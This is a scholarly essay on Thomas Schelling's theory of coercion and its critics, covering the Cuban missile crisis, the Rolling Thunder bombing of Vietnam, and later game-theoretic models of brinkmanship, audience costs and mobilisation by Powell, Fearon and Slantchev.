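|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | −1.2 | 0 | Stop |
| 50% | 40% | −4.5 | −4 | Stop |
| 50% | 50% | −4.5 | −5 | Step |
| 90% | 90% | −8.9 | −9 | Step |

A threat to shoot can stop a man even if the gunman probably would not carry it out, but it fails if the gunman would almost certainly shoot him whether or not he stopped. This is another drawback of trying to seem mad, because a threatener who seems out of control may convince his opponent that defiance is dangerous but that compliance is no safer.

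In deterrence, time usually strengthens the assurance, since each day that the man stays back and the gunman does not shoot makes the promise easier to believe. A gunman who orders him to go back a mile has no such record, and must somehow promise not to demand a second mile. Governments face the same problem when they offer rebels an amnesty, as do libraries when they offer to forgive fines on overdue books. Schelling faced it at home, where he sometimes tried to control his children with the vague threat of his anger, until one of them pointed out to another that "Daddy's mad already," which meant that behaving could no longer prevent it.

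### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began to install nuclear missiles in Cuba despite American warnings. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and Kennedy learned of the pictures two days later, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*.

Schelling read the warnings as a deterrent threat that had failed, either because it was unclear or because the Soviets did not believe it. The missiles could now stay in place unless Kennedy acted. One choice was brute force, but on 21 October the Air Force general Walter Sweeney told a White House meeting that an air strike would probably miss some of the known missiles even under the best conditions. Thomas Blanton, who describes the meeting in a survey for the Cold War International History Project (2024), adds that Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the President's brother,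 feared a strike could lead to general nuclear war.

On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. It could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but once the American ships were in place, they could wait for the Soviets to make the next move. The Soviet government had about 48 hours to tell its captains whether to turn back, and so had the last clear chance to avoid a clash. The Navy could have let the freighters through, but after Kennedy's announcement this would have been a humiliating retreat. In Schelling's view, the Americans had found a compellent threat with some of the advantages of a deterrent one.

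The demand was also unusually clear. The Soviets knew what to remove and could do so quickly, and the Americans had some means of checking. Both governments treated the dispute as a Caribbean one, which suited the United States because its forces were much stronger there. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. The blockade better explains why the freighters turned back than why the missiles left. To get the missiles removed, Kennedy also needed the threat of an attack on Cuba.

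### What the archives changed

Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, remarked that the two sides had been "eyeball-to-eyeball" and that the Soviets had just blinked. Peter Kornbluh of the National Security Archive says that this confrontation at sea never took place. Blanton found in the Cold War International History Project survey that Khrushchev had begun turning ships around almost immediately after Kennedy's speech. By 25 October he was telling the Presidium, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party (CPSU), that he would dismantle the missiles if the Americans promised not to touch Cuba, according to the meeting's notes (CPSU Central Committee, *Presidium Protocol 61*, 1962). This fits Schelling's account of the freighters quite well, since the Soviets used their last clear chance early.

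Two days later Khrushchev asked for more. The notes in the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) record that the Americans would probably not invade, though nobody could guarantee it, and that the Soviets would "end up victorious" if they could also get rid of American bases in Turkey and Pakistan. The United States had nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev seems to have demanded more as his fear of an invasion fell, as one would expect if the American threat had been influencing him.

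That afternoon an anti-aircraft missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. In the evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who described the meeting in a cable to Moscow that the National Security Archive has published in translation. Kennedy told him that the United States was determined to get rid of the missile bases, by bombing them if necessary. If the Soviets removed them, the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. It would also take its missiles out of Turkey within four or five months, as long as the Soviets kept this secret. Kennedy wanted an answer the next day, but called this "a request, and not an ultimatum".

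Kennedy also said that the Soviets would undoubtedly respond to the bombing somewhere in Europe, and that millions would die. In a commentary published with the cable, the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein argue that this admission weakened his threat by showing how much the United States would lose by carrying it out. They believe his concessions and frankness succeeded where "compellence alone might have failed". But Kennedy had also warned of a chain reaction that would be hard to stop, and of generals who were "itching for a fight". That sounds much like a threat that leaves something to chance, which can work even when both sides know that the side making it dreads war.

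The offer about Turkey may have come too late to change Khrushchev's mind. The CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) records the decision to dismantle the missiles in the first session on 28 October, and Dobrynin's report only in the continuation. The notes are too brief to prove that Khrushchev had not heard of the offer.

On 30 October Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný that they had been on the verge of war and he had needed to act fast. Castro had written to him that an invasion would come within 24 hours. Khrushchev claimed victory because the Americans had promised not to attack Cuba, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). He misled Novotný about Turkey, so his silence on that part of the deal is little evidence of how much it mattered to him. But he had been ready to settle for the promise on 25 October,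 which suggests that the threat of invasion and the promise not to invade mattered more to him than the Jupiter missiles in Turkey.

The promise also points to a gap in Schelling's explanation of how the crisis began. He blamed the American threat, but the assurance that Cuba would be safe without missiles may have been just as weak. After the Bay of Pigs landing failed in 1961, the United States ran a secret campaign against Castro called Operation Mongoose. One paper from July 1962 listed, as a serious option, using a provocation to overthrow him by military force. When McNamara saw such documents in 1989, he said that a Cuban leader might well have expected an invasion. If the Soviets expected one too, the American warnings gave them little reason to keep missiles out, since Cuba would be in danger either way.

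Kennedy's secrecy about the deal over Turkey supports what Schelling wrote about the embarrassment of giving in. Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts that only nine American officials knew of the deal. Rusk and McNamara denied it to Congress, and the surviving officials did not fully acknowledge it until 1989. Washington told its allies that it was replacing obsolete missiles with submarines, and began dismantling the Jupiters in April 1963, according to the National Security Archive. The Soviets had to rely on an unwritten promise, because Robert Kennedy had handed back a letter from Khrushchev that mentioned the deal. In a 1966 footnote, Schelling, evidently unaware that there had been a bargain over Turkey, used the public's suspicion of one to show how hard it is to disguise compliance.

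The blockade was also less safe than it looked. Each of the four Soviet submarines sent to Cuba carried a nuclear torpedo, and the Americans did not know this. On 27 October the US Navy dropped small depth charges to force one of them to the surface. Its captain thought war had broken out and ordered his crew to arm the torpedo, but a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. The Soviets had also brought almost a hundred smaller nuclear weapons to Cuba, which made an American attack far more dangerous. But like the hidden Chinese army in Korea, these weapons could not deter people who did not know about them.

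A Pentagon study written about two weeks after the Cuban missile crisis called it "a controlled conflict". The study was written without knowledge of the deal over Turkey and credited the outcome to American readiness for "serious military action", according to the National Security Archive. In early 1965 the United States began bombing North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the war in the South.

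## Vietnam and the first critics, 1964 to 1989

The bombing of North Vietnam was a much longer and more violent attempt at compellence than the blockade of Cuba. North Vietnam was directing and supplying the Vietcong, the Communist insurgents in the South, and President Johnson wanted it to stop. His advisers hoped to persuade its leaders by bombing a little at a time, leaving them plenty to lose.

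Johnson first used the method, on a smaller scale, in August 1964, when he ordered air strikes in reply to reports that North Vietnamese boats had twice attacked American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Schelling praised the strikes in *Arms and Influence* as "an expressive bit of repartee", a passage quoted in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg, 1970). Historians now accept that the second attack never happened, according to *Tempered by war* (Basha i Novosejt and McNulty, 2022). North Vietnam's leaders can hardly have understood the strikes as a reply to an attack they had not made.

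The sustained campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, began in March 1965 with strikes on an ammunition depot and a naval base. Almost two weeks passed before the next raid. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* quotes Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon, who feared that the enemy had so far noticed only "a few isolated thunderclaps". In May the United States stopped bombing for five days. Dean Rusk later compared the pause to a phone call that Hanoi had failed to pick up. *When Narratives Clash* (Cooper, 2017) adds a comment from Townsend Hoopes, a Defense Department official, that Rusk never explained why Washington had not let the phone ring longer.

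In the first six months of Rolling Thunder, American and South Vietnamese aircraft flew over 15,000 sorties against the North. A 1965 article reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Folly of "Strategic Persuasion"* reported signs that the pressure was beginning to work. But the chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, lists an intelligence appraisal from that November with "few bright spots". *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b* recounts that by 1967 McNamara was trying to reduce the bombing, with the support of his aide John McNaughton. When Johnson ended it on 31 October 1968, North Vietnam was still fighting. Clodfelter, in *Air Power and Limited War*, concludes that the bombing contributed little to Johnson's goal of a stable, non-Communist South Vietnam.

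Air & Space Forces Magazine blames the strategy set in Washington, where civilians discounted military advice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted a sudden, heavy attack. Ellsberg, who took part in the planning, thought such an attack would have worked no better and might have been a disaster.

### Why the pressure failed

Ellsberg compared the campaign with the Cuban missile crisis, which seemed to have shown that gradual pressure could work even when the generals said only an attack would.

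| | Cuba, 1962 | North Vietnam, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| What Washington demanded | Remove the missiles | Stop supporting the war in the South, in ways it never spelled out |
| What force could do if the threat failed | Destroy the missiles | Punish the North, but not remove its people from the South |
| What compliance would cost the opponent | Something less than vital | A struggle vital to the ruling party |
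| American public support | Broad and visible | Doubtful over a long war |

Ellsberg explained the difference using the critical risk from his 1959 lecture. The bank teller, who would lose 20 by paying and 100 by being attacked, should pay once the risk of attack passes 20 per cent. A government that would lose 90 on the same scale by giving up the war in the South should hold out until the risk of bombing passes 90 per cent. If it would lose 120, it should hold out even if bombing is certain. Ellsberg judged that North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher than the Soviet Union's had been, and that American threats against it were much less believable.

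The threats were hard to believe partly because Johnson had won the 1964 election while opposing Barry Goldwater's calls for bombing. Hanoi could see that voters had rewarded him for implying that he would stay out of a large war. Johnson's officials had private lists of what they wanted, such as the withdrawal of infiltrated troops and an end to radio contact with the Vietcong, but they disagreed about how much to insist on. McNaughton called the chosen policy "progressive squeeze-and-talk". Ellsberg thought it attracted so many advisers partly because it did not specify what the talk would be about.

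Schelling discussed the bombing in *Arms and Influence* while it was still going on. Newspapers were complaining that Johnson had not made his aims clear, and Schelling suggested that a vague demand might be less embarrassing to obey. But he also thought Washington might not know what to ask for. It could not be sure how far Hanoi controlled the Vietcong or which kinds of help the Vietcong most needed, and Hanoi might not know either. The United States might therefore be demanding a result rather than specific actions, like a father who tells his son to get better grades. It is hard to tell whether the other side has complied with such a demand.

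Schelling also saw a problem of timing, since a government can't usefully bomb for six weeks and offer to stop once the Vietcong have been quiet for six months. The bombing also turned any concession into a visible surrender. He wrote that if pressure stiffens resistance in this way, "the compellent threat defeats itself."

He also warned against treating a government as one person. Changing some minds within a government may not be enough, because the people who feel the pressure may not be in charge. Japan surrendered in 1945 partly because power shifted within its government. Hitler could not be coerced, though some of his generals could, and their plot against him failed.

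*Arms and Influence* already contains much of the explanation for Rolling Thunder's failure, but Schelling did not use it to predict that failure. He wrote that the public knew too little to judge the campaign.

### Did Schelling shape the campaign?

The journalist Fred Kaplan has made the boldest claim for Schelling's influence. In a 2005 article, whose opening appears in History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, he wrote that Schelling played a "crucial role" in devising the strategy that took the United States into the war. His evidence is mainly a conversation between Schelling and McNaughton, which he had described in his 1983 book *The Wizards of Armageddon*. McNaughton, an old friend of Schelling's, had taken a Pentagon job on his recommendation after Schelling turned down a post there. McNaughton asked Schelling what sort of bombing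 would send Hanoi the right signals. According to Kaplan, they could not find a plausible answer, and Schelling advised only that the bombing should show results within about three weeks.

Sent (2006) also says in *Some Like it Cold* that Schelling inspired Rolling Thunder, but she takes the story of this conversation from Kaplan, so her paper is not independent evidence. Echevarria (2018) finds it unclear in *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* how involved Schelling was. He notes that Robert Dodge vigorously disputes Kaplan's account in his biography of Schelling, and that Schelling denied any direct influence on American policy.

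Basha i Novosejt and McNulty offer better evidence, drawn from McNaughton's wartime diaries. They find that he did turn to Schelling's ideas about signalling, and that he was hopeful about the bombing at first but later came to doubt it. But they also find that Walt Rostow, another of Johnson's advisers, had recommended bombing as early as 1961. Rostow had helped pick bombing targets in Germany during the Second World War and remained convinced that air power could win wars.

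Ellsberg thought it "highly unlikely" that officials had consciously applied Schelling's theory. He traced the policy to proposals that Rostow and Taylor made in 1961, and believed Schelling had put into abstract form what many in Washington already assumed. Summers, an army colonel, thought theory had more influence. He cited the defence analyst Stephen Peter Rosen, who argued that writing on limited war had helped persuade Johnson, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy to treat war as bargaining.

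Schelling's ideas therefore probably affected how one important office thought about the bombing. They do not explain why the United States bombed, since others had wanted to for years. Kaplan's story does not support his conclusion well. If Schelling had no answer to McNaughton's question, he did not supply the plan. The government also ignored his one piece of concrete advice for more than three years. The conversation is better evidence that an official could not use the theory to choose targets or predict how Hanoi would interpret the bombing.

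### Killing as a move in a game

Moral criticism had begun before the bombing. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), Anatol Rapoport, himself a game theorist, objected to strategists who multiplied the cost of a nuclear war by its probability. Nobody can count how often such wars follow a given policy, so the probability is a guess presented as a measurement. He also thought that the language of moves and payoffs let people plan mass killing without facing what they were planning. The political scientist Philip Green argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that deterrence theorists were passing off political choices as neutral science.

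Rapoport's point about numbers does not affect some of Schelling's results. In the attack game, bigger bombs do not make a promise of certain retaliation more believable, whatever the exact payoffs, as long as retaliating would leave the defender worse off than conceding. But a government deciding how much risk to run needs actual figures, and a President may be unable to tell a 1 per cent risk from a 30 per cent risk.

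Schelling answered the moral charge by saying that he was explaining how threats work, and that governments that understood this might not have to carry them out. In her introduction to a 2020 edition of *Arms and Influence*, Anne-Marie Slaughter recalls a proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard that Schelling rejected. Szilard wanted the United States to publish a "price list" of the Soviet cities it would destroy for each country the Soviets attacked, and to accept the loss of American cities in return. Slaughter accepts that Schelling did not mean to prescribe policy, but thinks that any policymaker who reads the book will be guided by it.

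The defence works better for deterrence than for compellence. A deterrent threat that succeeds hurts nobody, while Rolling Thunder killed people from the start to show that the United States could kill more. Someone may accept everything Schelling wrote about why threats succeed and still think it wrong to make them. The moral critics therefore weakened the theory more as advice than as an account of coercion.

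### Theory without cases

In *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), Alexander George and Richard Smoke criticized deterrence theorists for reasoning from assumptions and using history only for illustration. They studied eleven cases from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the Cuban missile crisis. In these cases, challengers seldom defied an American commitment outright and more often looked for a way around it, through a limited probe or pressure they could stop if it became dangerous. George and Smoke concluded that threats often only buy time, and that a government may also need to offer the challenger something.

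Schelling had described such probes as salami tactics, so these cases partly support him. But they undermine the assumption, convenient in a simple game model, that the challenger either attacks or does nothing. Robert Jervis's review of the field, "Deterrence Theory Revisited" (1979), made the broader complaint that the theorists had done little to test their ideas and had paid far more attention to threats than to rewards or to changing what an opponent wanted.

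Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal answered the case studies in 1989. They argued that historians of crises mostly study cases where deterrence has already begun to fail. If threats dissuade 90 of 100 governments that consider an attack, and the other 10 start crises, someone who studies only those crises will see only failures. They also argued that a theory of rational choice predicts what leaders do and need not describe how they think.

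Their argument weakens the case against deterrence but does not show that deterrence works, because the 90 successes leave little evidence. It also does not defend compellence in Vietnam, where everyone could see that the demand had been made and not met.

Echevarria believes the problem is wanting a formula at all. He borrows the term "positive doctrine" from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who denied that anyone could build a model that a commander could always rely on. In his view, analysts who ask why Rolling Thunder failed presume that it should have worked. They then refine the model and expect whatever worked once to work again. He points out that the American campaigns against Native Americans, one of Schelling's examples, mixed negotiation, hunger, terror and attempts to set tribes against each other. Nobody can say which of these made a tribe give in, and perhaps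 none would have worked without the others.

This is a good reason not to use the theory as a set of instructions, but it does not make the theory worthless. Echevarria himself lists conditions that Schelling set for coercion, including a believable threat, a believable promise of relief, enough pain to outweigh the benefits of defiance, and a workable deadline. Rolling Thunder met few of them. The conditions might have served officials better as reasons to hesitate than as instructions.

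He also quotes Schelling's later remark that the Americans had hoped to show the Vietcong which side could bear more pain, "but they weren't rational." Ellsberg's explanation is more convincing. Hanoi's leaders cared more about the outcome than the Americans did, and expected American politics to wear down Johnson's resolve before bombing wore down theirs. They acted much as the theory predicts for a side with a very high critical risk.

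### Leaders who need to attack

After hearing Schelling lecture on *Arms and Influence* in 1965, Janice Stein predicted that the bombing would fail, according to a note in Lebow's *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006). Lebow, her later co-author, argues that people recognise a signal only through their own history and culture, and that Schelling's deductions left these out. In the 1980s Stein and Lebow drew a psychological criticism from historical crises. They found that leaders often challenged a commitment because they felt weak. Egypt's leaders knew that Israel was stronger, but they attacked it in 1973 because they could not bear the status quo. Argentina's military rulers faced unrest at home when they seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

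The attack game can also represent an attacker acting from weakness. Suppose its payoff for leaving the ally alone is −5 instead of 0, because its government may fall. It should then attack unless the chance of retaliation is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent, compared with 9 per cent before. A defender who assumes the attacker is only an opportunist will badly underestimate how much deterrence is needed, and making more threats may deepen the fear that is driving the attack.

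Misperception is a more serious problem for the theory. In the game, the attacker's estimate of the risk does not depend on its wish to attack. But Lebow and Stein found leaders who first decided that they had to act and then persuaded themselves that the other side would not respond. If desperation lowers the estimate from 60 per cent to 5, the attacker goes ahead even though, given the true risk and its own payoffs, it would do better to hold back. A defender may meet all the conditions for a credible commitment and still fail to deter such a leader. Achen and Snidal could reply that a theory may predict well on average even if some leaders deceive themselves, but that would be little help to a government facing one of them.

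### Rational players and irrational threats

Frank Zagare argued in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (1987), on logical rather than historical grounds, that deterrence theory was inconsistent. Deterrence theorists assumed that an attacker would weigh costs sensibly and hold back, but they relied on a defender who would retaliate even though retaliation was its worst option. In the attack game, the attacker has to be rational enough to fear losing 10, but the defender has to choose −10 over −1, which contradicts the theory's assumption that both players are rational.

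The charge is fair against a government that only announces it will retaliate, or that hopes to look mad, but it is weaker against Schelling's main argument, in which the defender acts beforehand to make conceding impossible or worse than retaliating. Schelling argued that a country bound to destroy the world if its rules were broken would never need to do so, provided the enemy understood this and kept control of itself. He added that such a commitment was hard to make believable, because the Soviets would expect the Americans to think again and find a way out.

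Zagare's objection depends on whether a President can be bound. If he can always reconsider, commitment does not answer the objection, and the defender has to rely on a shared risk or on the attacker's doubts about what the defender would prefer when the time came. Game theorists were by then building models in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs, so that a rational attacker can fear retaliation from a rational defender.

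## Formal models of threats and signals, 1988 to 2005

In the models that answered Zagare's objection, the attacker does not know what kind of defender it faces. A resolved defender would rather fight than lose an ally, while an unresolved one would rather lose the ally. Game theorists call the possible kinds of player "types" and what a player knows only about itself "private information". An equilibrium in such a game is a plan for every type and a set of beliefs about the other side. No type can gain by changing its plan, and each player's beliefs must follow from what it has seen and from the other side's plans. Suppose half of all defenders are resolved, and that every resolved defender sends troops to the ally but only one unresolved defender in three does. An attacker who sees troops should raise its estimate that the defender is resolved from 50 to 75 per cent. But if unresolved defenders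 did better by sending troops than by keeping them home, all of them would send troops, and the attacker would learn nothing from seeing them.

Statements have the same weakness. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) observes that if a statement could convince an opponent, leaders who lacked resolve would make it too, so the opponent would have no reason to believe it.

### Powell's brinkmanship model

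The political scientist Robert Powell added private information to Schelling's account of nuclear crises. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell 1987) gave Ellsberg's critical risk a firmer basis in game theory. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988) then made each side unsure of the other's resolve, and Powell developed the models further in a 1990 book. In these models, two states take turns, and each can either quit or raise the shared risk of disaster and leave the next choice to its opponent.

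The attacker in the attack game gets 1 if it prevails, 0 if it quits and −10 if there is a disaster. Suppose it can take one more step that carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster, and that it will quit afterwards if the defender doesn't. If the defender gives way with probability *x*, the step is worth 0.98*x* − 0.2 on average, so the attacker should take it only if *x* is above about 20 per cent. If the step carries a 5 per cent risk, *x* must be above 53 per cent. The attacker would run a risk of 1/11, its full resolve, only if the defender were certain to give way.

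Each refusal also changes what the attacker believes. Suppose the attacker starts by thinking the defender equally likely to be resolved or unresolved. A resolved defender never quits, and an unresolved one quits six times in ten. The chance that the defender will quit is then 30 per cent, so the 2 per cent step is worth taking. If the defender stands firm, the attacker should lower its estimate that the defender is unresolved to 29 per cent. The chance of quitting next time falls to 17 per cent, so the attacker should give up. In an equilibrium, an unresolved defender can quit six times in ten only if quitting and pretending to be resolved for another turn are equally good for it.

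Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, simplifies the crisis further. In his model, the risk rises with time, and each state decides how long to hold on. He calculates each state's resolve with what amounts to Ellsberg's formula for the critical risk. He compares the crisis to an auction in which the states bid risk instead of money. The higher bidder wins, but both states run only the risk that the lower bidder accepted, because the risk stops growing when one of them quits. A state that knows it will be outbid should not bid. A crisis therefore happens only when it is unclear which side is more resolute.

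### What survives of Schelling's account

Much of Schelling's argument holds in Powell's model. Two states that can destroy each other can still exert pressure through a shared risk, and a state will accept more risk when it has more at stake. Powell thinks the historians and strategists who read Schelling as requiring bold leaders, including Trachtenberg, misunderstood him. The model requires only that leaders hate raising the risk and hate backing down more, which is close to Trachtenberg's own description of American officials during the Cuban missile crisis.

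In the model, the risk usually stops rising far below the lower of the two sides' limits. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent would accept a 10 per cent risk to be sure of winning, but it runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent because holding on a little longer only slightly improves its chance of winning. Powell describes the numbers behind such examples as merely suggestive.

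In a 1988 paper, Powell calls Schelling's picture of a contest of resolve misleading, because the more resolute state may lose and greater resolve may make a state less likely to win. Chicken shows how this can happen. If driver B must pay a fine of 3 for yielding, the greatest risk of a crash he will accept for a chance to win, rather than yield to a driver who holds, rises from 18 to 45 per cent. But, as before, when both drivers leave the choice to chance, the fine makes A hold four times in ten instead of once, because B would always hold if A held less often. B's chance of winning therefore falls from 9 to 6 per cent.

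Powell also found that reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable, so better information may not always make war less likely. A state that overestimates its opponent's resolve may leave that opponent alone, but may start a crisis after learning the truth.

In a 2003 article, Powell applies the model to missile defence, which President George W. Bush had ordered the United States to deploy in December 2002. Suppose a state would lose 1 by conceding and 10 in a nuclear attack, so that its resolve is 10 per cent. A defence that halves the expected damage raises its resolve to 20 per cent, and one that removes four-fifths of the damage raises it to 50 per cent. If these defences work by stopping a missile half the time or four times in five, a state that ran the greatest risk its resolve allowed would still face a 10 per cent chance of being hit, because the higher risk of attack it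 accepted would cancel out the added protection.

Powell finds that against a small nuclear state with high resolve, a better American defence can make it less clear which side is more resolute. He concludes that unless the defence is extremely good, it will probably raise the chance of a nuclear weapon striking the United States, even if nobody overestimates how well it works.

### Why states miss a bargain

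Schelling's house buyer and seller could lose a sale that both wanted, and the political scientist James Fearon saw war as a similar failure. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that two rational states will almost always have some settlement that both prefer to war, because both lose something by fighting. An explanation of war must therefore show why they did not reach that settlement. It is not enough to say that no world government prevents them from fighting, or that each expects to gain more than it loses.

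Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. State A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. War is then worth 45 to A and 25 to B. Any division that gives A between 45 and 75 would leave both better off than war would.

They may miss this range because of private information. Suppose B does not know whether war would cost A 15 or 35. If it would cost 35, A would accept as little as 25. B can offer 45, which A will accept in either case, and keep 55. Or it can offer 25, keeping 75 if A accepts and going to war if A refuses. If B thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that A's costs are high, the low offer is worth 60 to it on average, so it makes that offer and accepts a 30 per cent risk of war. A could prevent the war by proving that its costs are low. But an A with high costs would also claim that they were low, to get 45 instead of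 25.

Fearon's other main explanation is a commitment problem. Suppose a war now would be worth 45 a year to A for ten years, or 450 in all. B is growing stronger and from next year will be able to push A down to 5 a year. Even if B gives A the entire territory this year, A would get only 145 by keeping the peace: 100 this year and 45 over the next nine. B would gladly promise to be more generous later, but nobody could make it keep the promise. Fearon attributes such a war to the rising state's inability to bind itself, not to the shift in power alone.

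He also considered disputes over things that states cannot divide, such as the Spanish throne, but found this explanation less convincing because governments can usually offer compensation.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A state with low war costs needs a signal that a state with high costs would not want to copy. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, suggested that leaders can send one by risking their political standing. At each moment in his model of a crisis, a leader can attack, back down or escalate. Audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down, grow as the public confrontation continues. A leader who does not want to fight has reason to back down early, so one who keeps escalating becomes more believable.

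Suppose each of two leaders would lose 2 by conceding and 4 by going to war. Audience costs add 0.5 a week to a president's loss from backing down and 0.25 a week to a dictator's. The president would lose as much by backing down as by fighting after four weeks, and the dictator after eight. In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. He suggested that democracies may therefore be better at making their intentions clear. But if both leaders pass the point where backing down becomes worse than fighting, they will fight. Snyder and Borghard note that, on this theory, opponents could become committed to fighting over something that would not otherwise justify a war.

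In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) calls this kind of signal tying hands. He compares it with sinking costs, which means taking a costly step at the start, such as mobilising troops, whatever happens later. An example shows the difference. A defender is equally likely to be resolved or unresolved. Losing an ally would cost a resolved defender 6 and an unresolved one 2, while war would cost either of them 4.

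One attacker in five is determined to attack whatever the defender does. The rest are opportunists, who gain 3 if the defender concedes and lose 2 if it fights. They attack if they think the chance of a fight is below 60 per cent, and without a signal they all attack.

Suppose first that the defender can sink costs by spending money on something with no military value. If the spending convinces opportunists that the defender is resolved, an unresolved defender who copied it would lose the ally only to determined attackers. Its average loss would be 0.4, which is 1.6 better than losing the ally for certain. A resolved defender must therefore spend slightly more than 1.6 to distinguish itself, and it is willing to because it would otherwise have to fight every attacker.

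Suppose the defender can instead make a public pledge. An audience cost of 1 would achieve nothing, because an unresolved defender could make the pledge and still concede if attacked. But if the audience cost is above 2, even an unresolved defender would rather fight than break the pledge. Opportunists therefore don't attack a defender who has pledged. Both types of defender make the pledge, and each then fights only the determined attackers, losing 0.8 on average.

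| | Resolved defender's average payoff | Unresolved defender's average payoff | Average of the two | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | −4 | −2 | −3 | 50% |
| Sinking costs | −2.4 | −2 | −2.2 | 10% |
| Tying hands | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 20% |

Fearon's model produces the same pattern. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they incur the audience cost only if they break the pledge, and none of them do. But tying hands makes war more likely than sinking costs does. In the example, this is because unresolved defenders then fight determined attackers to whom they would otherwise have conceded.

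In either case, no defender bluffs by sending the signal and then conceding. Sunk costs are too expensive for an unresolved defender to copy, while a strong pledge makes even an unresolved defender willing to fight. Only the pledge is a commitment in Schelling's sense. Sunk money is already gone when an attack comes, whether or not the defender fights, so spending it can reveal the defender's preferences but cannot change them.

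The result also depends on how an opponent interprets a signal it did not expect. Game theorists often assume that if only a resolved player could gain from sending a signal, the opponent will conclude that the sender is resolved. This assumption rules out equilibria in which some players bluff. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that prevents bluffs in his model does not seem to prevent all bluffs in real crises.

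### Mobilisation does both

Slantchev argues that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands. The government pays for the troops whether or not it goes to war, and because troops are usually useful in a war, having them ready makes fighting more attractive to it than before.

In Slantchev's 2005 model, the holder of a territory decides how much to mobilise. A challenger, which alone knows how much it values the territory, then mobilises or gives up. If the challenger mobilises, the holder can concede or stand firm. If the holder stands firm, the challenger decides whether to attack. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much both have mobilised. Slantchev works through two cases in which the territory is worth 0.6 to the holder and anything from 0 to 1 to the challenger.

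| | War costs the challenger 0.35 | War costs the challenger 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder spends on mobilisation | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Challenger gives up if it values the territory at | less than 0.33 | less than 0.36 |
| The two sides fight if the challenger values it at | never | 0.36 to 0.55 |
| Holder concedes if the challenger values it at | 0.33 or more | 0.55 or more |
| Chance of war | 0 | 19% |

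When war is costly for the challenger, the holder saves money by mobilising very little. A challenger who values the territory at between 0.33 and 0.42 can then bluff by mobilising. The holder concedes, although the challenger would have backed down if the holder had stood firm. About 13 per cent of the challengers who mobilise are bluffing. The holder could stop them by spending about 0.28, but the territory is not worth the extra expense to it.

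This contradicts Fearon's result because mobilising troops costs money even if the opponent gives in, while a pledge carries a penalty only if the leader breaks it. A resolved leader expects to keep the pledge, and so can make it too strong for any bluffer to copy. A resolved challenger that mobilises troops may stop at a level that some bluffers can afford. The challenger's mobilisation also makes war worse for the holder, which a pledge cannot do.

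When war does the challenger little harm, challengers who value the territory most spend 0.5 and get it without a fight. Those who value it somewhat less spend less and go to war. So the most determined challenger is not always the most dangerous, and keeping the peace can require more troops than fighting.

In the model, mobilisation can also create a commitment, as burning a bridge does for Schelling's general. Suppose the holder knows that the challenger values the territory at 0.5. The holder's best possible payoff from war is −0.02, so at the outset it would rather concede and get 0. But if it spends 0.37 on mobilisation, conceding would leave it with −0.37, while fighting would leave it with about −0.05. It will then fight, and the challenger, seeing this, gives up.

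If the holder does not know how much the challenger values the territory, it spends only 0.25. That is enough to make the holder stand firm but not enough to make this challenger give up, so they fight. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace* (Slantchev 2004), an earlier version of the article, illustrates this path to war with China's entry into the Korean War. Uncertainty leads both sides to mobilise too little to frighten the other but enough to make themselves willing to fight. By the time fighting starts, neither is mistaken about the other's willingness to fight.

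Dictatorships can mobilise troops as well as democracies can, so Slantchev's argument weakens the claim that democracies have a special advantage in making threats believable. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation on the same problem, likewise finds that investing in military strength can be a better signal than tying one's hands, because the investment is still useful if deterrence fails.

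### What the models assume

Powell's simplified model assumes a process that makes disaster more likely as a crisis continues. States can choose when to stop the process but not how quickly the danger grows. The model therefore cannot show whether real crises are dangerous enough to frighten anyone, or whether leaders would escalate after an accident. It also keeps the payoffs fixed, which leaves out the anger and humiliation that Pauly and McDermott think can change a leader's choices during a crisis.

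The players also know the odds of meeting each type of opponent. In the signalling example, every attacker knows that half of all defenders are resolved. A government facing a particular opponent has no such statistics. Two governments may start with different guesses, and both may have overlooked the type of opponent they actually face.

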